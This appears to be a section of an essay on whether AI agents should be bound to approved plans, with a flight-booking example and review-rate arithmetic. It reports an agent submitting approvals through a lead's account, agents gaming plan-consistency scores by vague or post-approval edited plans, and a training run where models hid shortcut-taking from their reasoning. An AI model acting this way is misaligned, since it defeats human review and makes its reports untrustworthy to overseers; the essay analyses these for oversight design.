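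A record of approval doesn't prove that a person approved the change. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change to its main code. For 71 of the 263 changes merged under this rule, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

### Can another model review the plan?

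A second model can read every plan, even when a human reviewer would get bored, and some developers already use one. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, one developer reports giving specifications for tricky tasks to GPT-5 Pro, which improved the plan "surprisingly often". This is one person's impression, without a comparison to unreviewed plans.

The model that wrote the plan should probably not review it in the same conversation. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites an experiment in which a reviewer that started a fresh session found more deliberately inserted errors than a second review in the original session. A fresh session removes the earlier reasoning, which might lead the reviewer to repeat the planner's assumptions. It doesn't remove mistakes the model learned in training, such as the one about Flex fares.

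Using a model from a different company may help with that, though the earlier evidence on voting shows that leading models share many errors. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) tested such reviews on 20 pairs of coding turns and found that they could reveal significant problems. But those reviewers could see the code the agent had already written, whereas someone reviewing a plan has to predict what will happen.

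The same project also found a bug that could make its software count a cancelled review as a completed one. If a binding plan starts automatically once review is complete, a bug like this would force the agent to follow a plan whose review was never finished.

Access to facts may matter more than the choice of reviewing model, since Oota and colleagues found that ratings based only on a plan's text barely predicted success. A reviewer who has the airline's fare conditions can check in a minute whether Flex is refundable.

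### Matching the plan only on paper

A consistency score measures how well an agent's actions match its plan, so the agent can raise it by changing either one. Enforcement may therefore make the plan less informative, a possibility left out of the argument so far.

The easiest way to make an agent's actions match its plan more often is to make the plan vaguer. Suppose an agent buys a refundable ticket in 70 of 100 runs and a non-refundable one in the other 30. If its plan is always "buy a refundable ticket", its actions match the plan 70% of the time. If its plan is always "buy a suitable ticket", they match 100% of the time, though it buys the same tickets.

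An agent can also change the plan after approval. If it has decided on the Flex fare, it can edit the plan to name that fare and then follow it perfectly. This can get the same score as honest replanning, which can earn full marks under the grading method in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*

In each row of this table, the agent buys the non-refundable Flex ticket and its actions match its current plan.

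| Plan the user approves | Plan when the agent pays | Can the user prevent the mistake by reading the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the Flex fare | Buy the Flex fare | Yes, if they know the fare conditions |
| Buy a suitable fare | Buy a suitable fare | No, because the plan doesn't name the fare |
| Buy a refundable fare | Buy the Flex fare | Only if the agent shows them the change |

Vague plans also arise without any pressure to be consistent. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed, and reported that agents misread goals or overlooked constraints when the plan left too much out. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), which examined plan files in open-source projects, suggests that teams should check whether a plan contains certain basic categories of information before using it. It leaves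 open whether plan files improve the work at all. To find out, it proposes comparing changes made with and without a plan file by how quickly developers accept them and how often they later undo them.

The risk depends on how the plan is enforced. Selecting actions to fit a plan already written, as SEAL does for robots, doesn't change how the model writes its next plan. Training the model to follow its plans does change this, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. Developers could produce the same effect by hand by trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest consistency score.

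The software can prevent later edits by storing the version of the plan the user approved and comparing the agent's actions with it. Any change would then need new approval. Vagueness is harder to rule out. A developer could test for it by giving the plan to someone who hasn't seen the run and asking which ticket the agent will buy. If training raises the consistency score but readers become worse at predicting the purchase, the plans have become less useful for oversight.

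### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

An accident at Google shows that training can change a model's written reasoning without improving its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that the run was small and not part of any production model.

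During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had more than halved. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

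The incident is evidence about binding plans only by analogy, because the penalty applied to the text and did not reward consistency between text and actions. Google's model could avoid the penalty by leaving something out, whereas a model rewarded for consistency can earn the reward by doing what it wrote, which is what the developer wants. The text also remained partly informative, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The lesson that applies to binding plans is that training pressure on text can make it a worse guide to behaviour, even as it looks more reassuring. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since models can already give answers that their reasoning doesn't support, as in the silent recoveries described earlier.

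### How good does review have to be?

A binding plan is safer than an advisory one only if review catches enough wrong plans to outweigh the cases where enforcement keeps the agent from recovering from a wrong plan. The earlier flight-booking example gives a rough idea of how many it must catch. Enforcement gained 6 bookings per 100 when the plan was right and lost 25 per 100 when it was wrong.

Suppose 30% of plans are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of them and replaces each with a right plan. The reviewer does the same whether plans are binding or advisory. Per 100 bookings, making the plans binding then changes the number of successes by:

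6 × (0.7 + 0.3c) − 25 × 0.3 × (1 − c) = 9.3c − 3.3

Enforcement gains bookings only if the reviewer catches more than about 35% of wrong plans (c > 0.35). Without review, it loses 3.3 bookings, and with perfect review it gains 6. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted 13% of the flawed ones. If the reviewer catches that share of wrong plans, enforcement still loses about 2 bookings. If each booking lost to a wrong plan counts ten times as much, the reviewer has to catch about 92% of wrong plans for enforcement to break even.

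The formula leaves out some of the value of predictability. A user who can rely on the plan spends less time watching the agent and avoids harmful departures from the plan, such as buying two tickets. With these benefits, binding the agent to its plan can be worthwhile even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of wrong plans. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never makes a correct plan wrong, but participants who edited the alarm plan sometimes did.

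A reviewer needs different things to catch a wrong plan, depending on how it went wrong. If the agent misunderstood the Flex fare, the reviewer needs the fare conditions and a plan specific enough to compare with them. If an attacker edits the plan after approval, the reviewer needs to see that it has changed. If the airline changes the conditions after approval, even a perfect reviewer will have approved the plan, because it was right at the time. Protecting the user then requires a second check, just before payment, that can stop the purchase.
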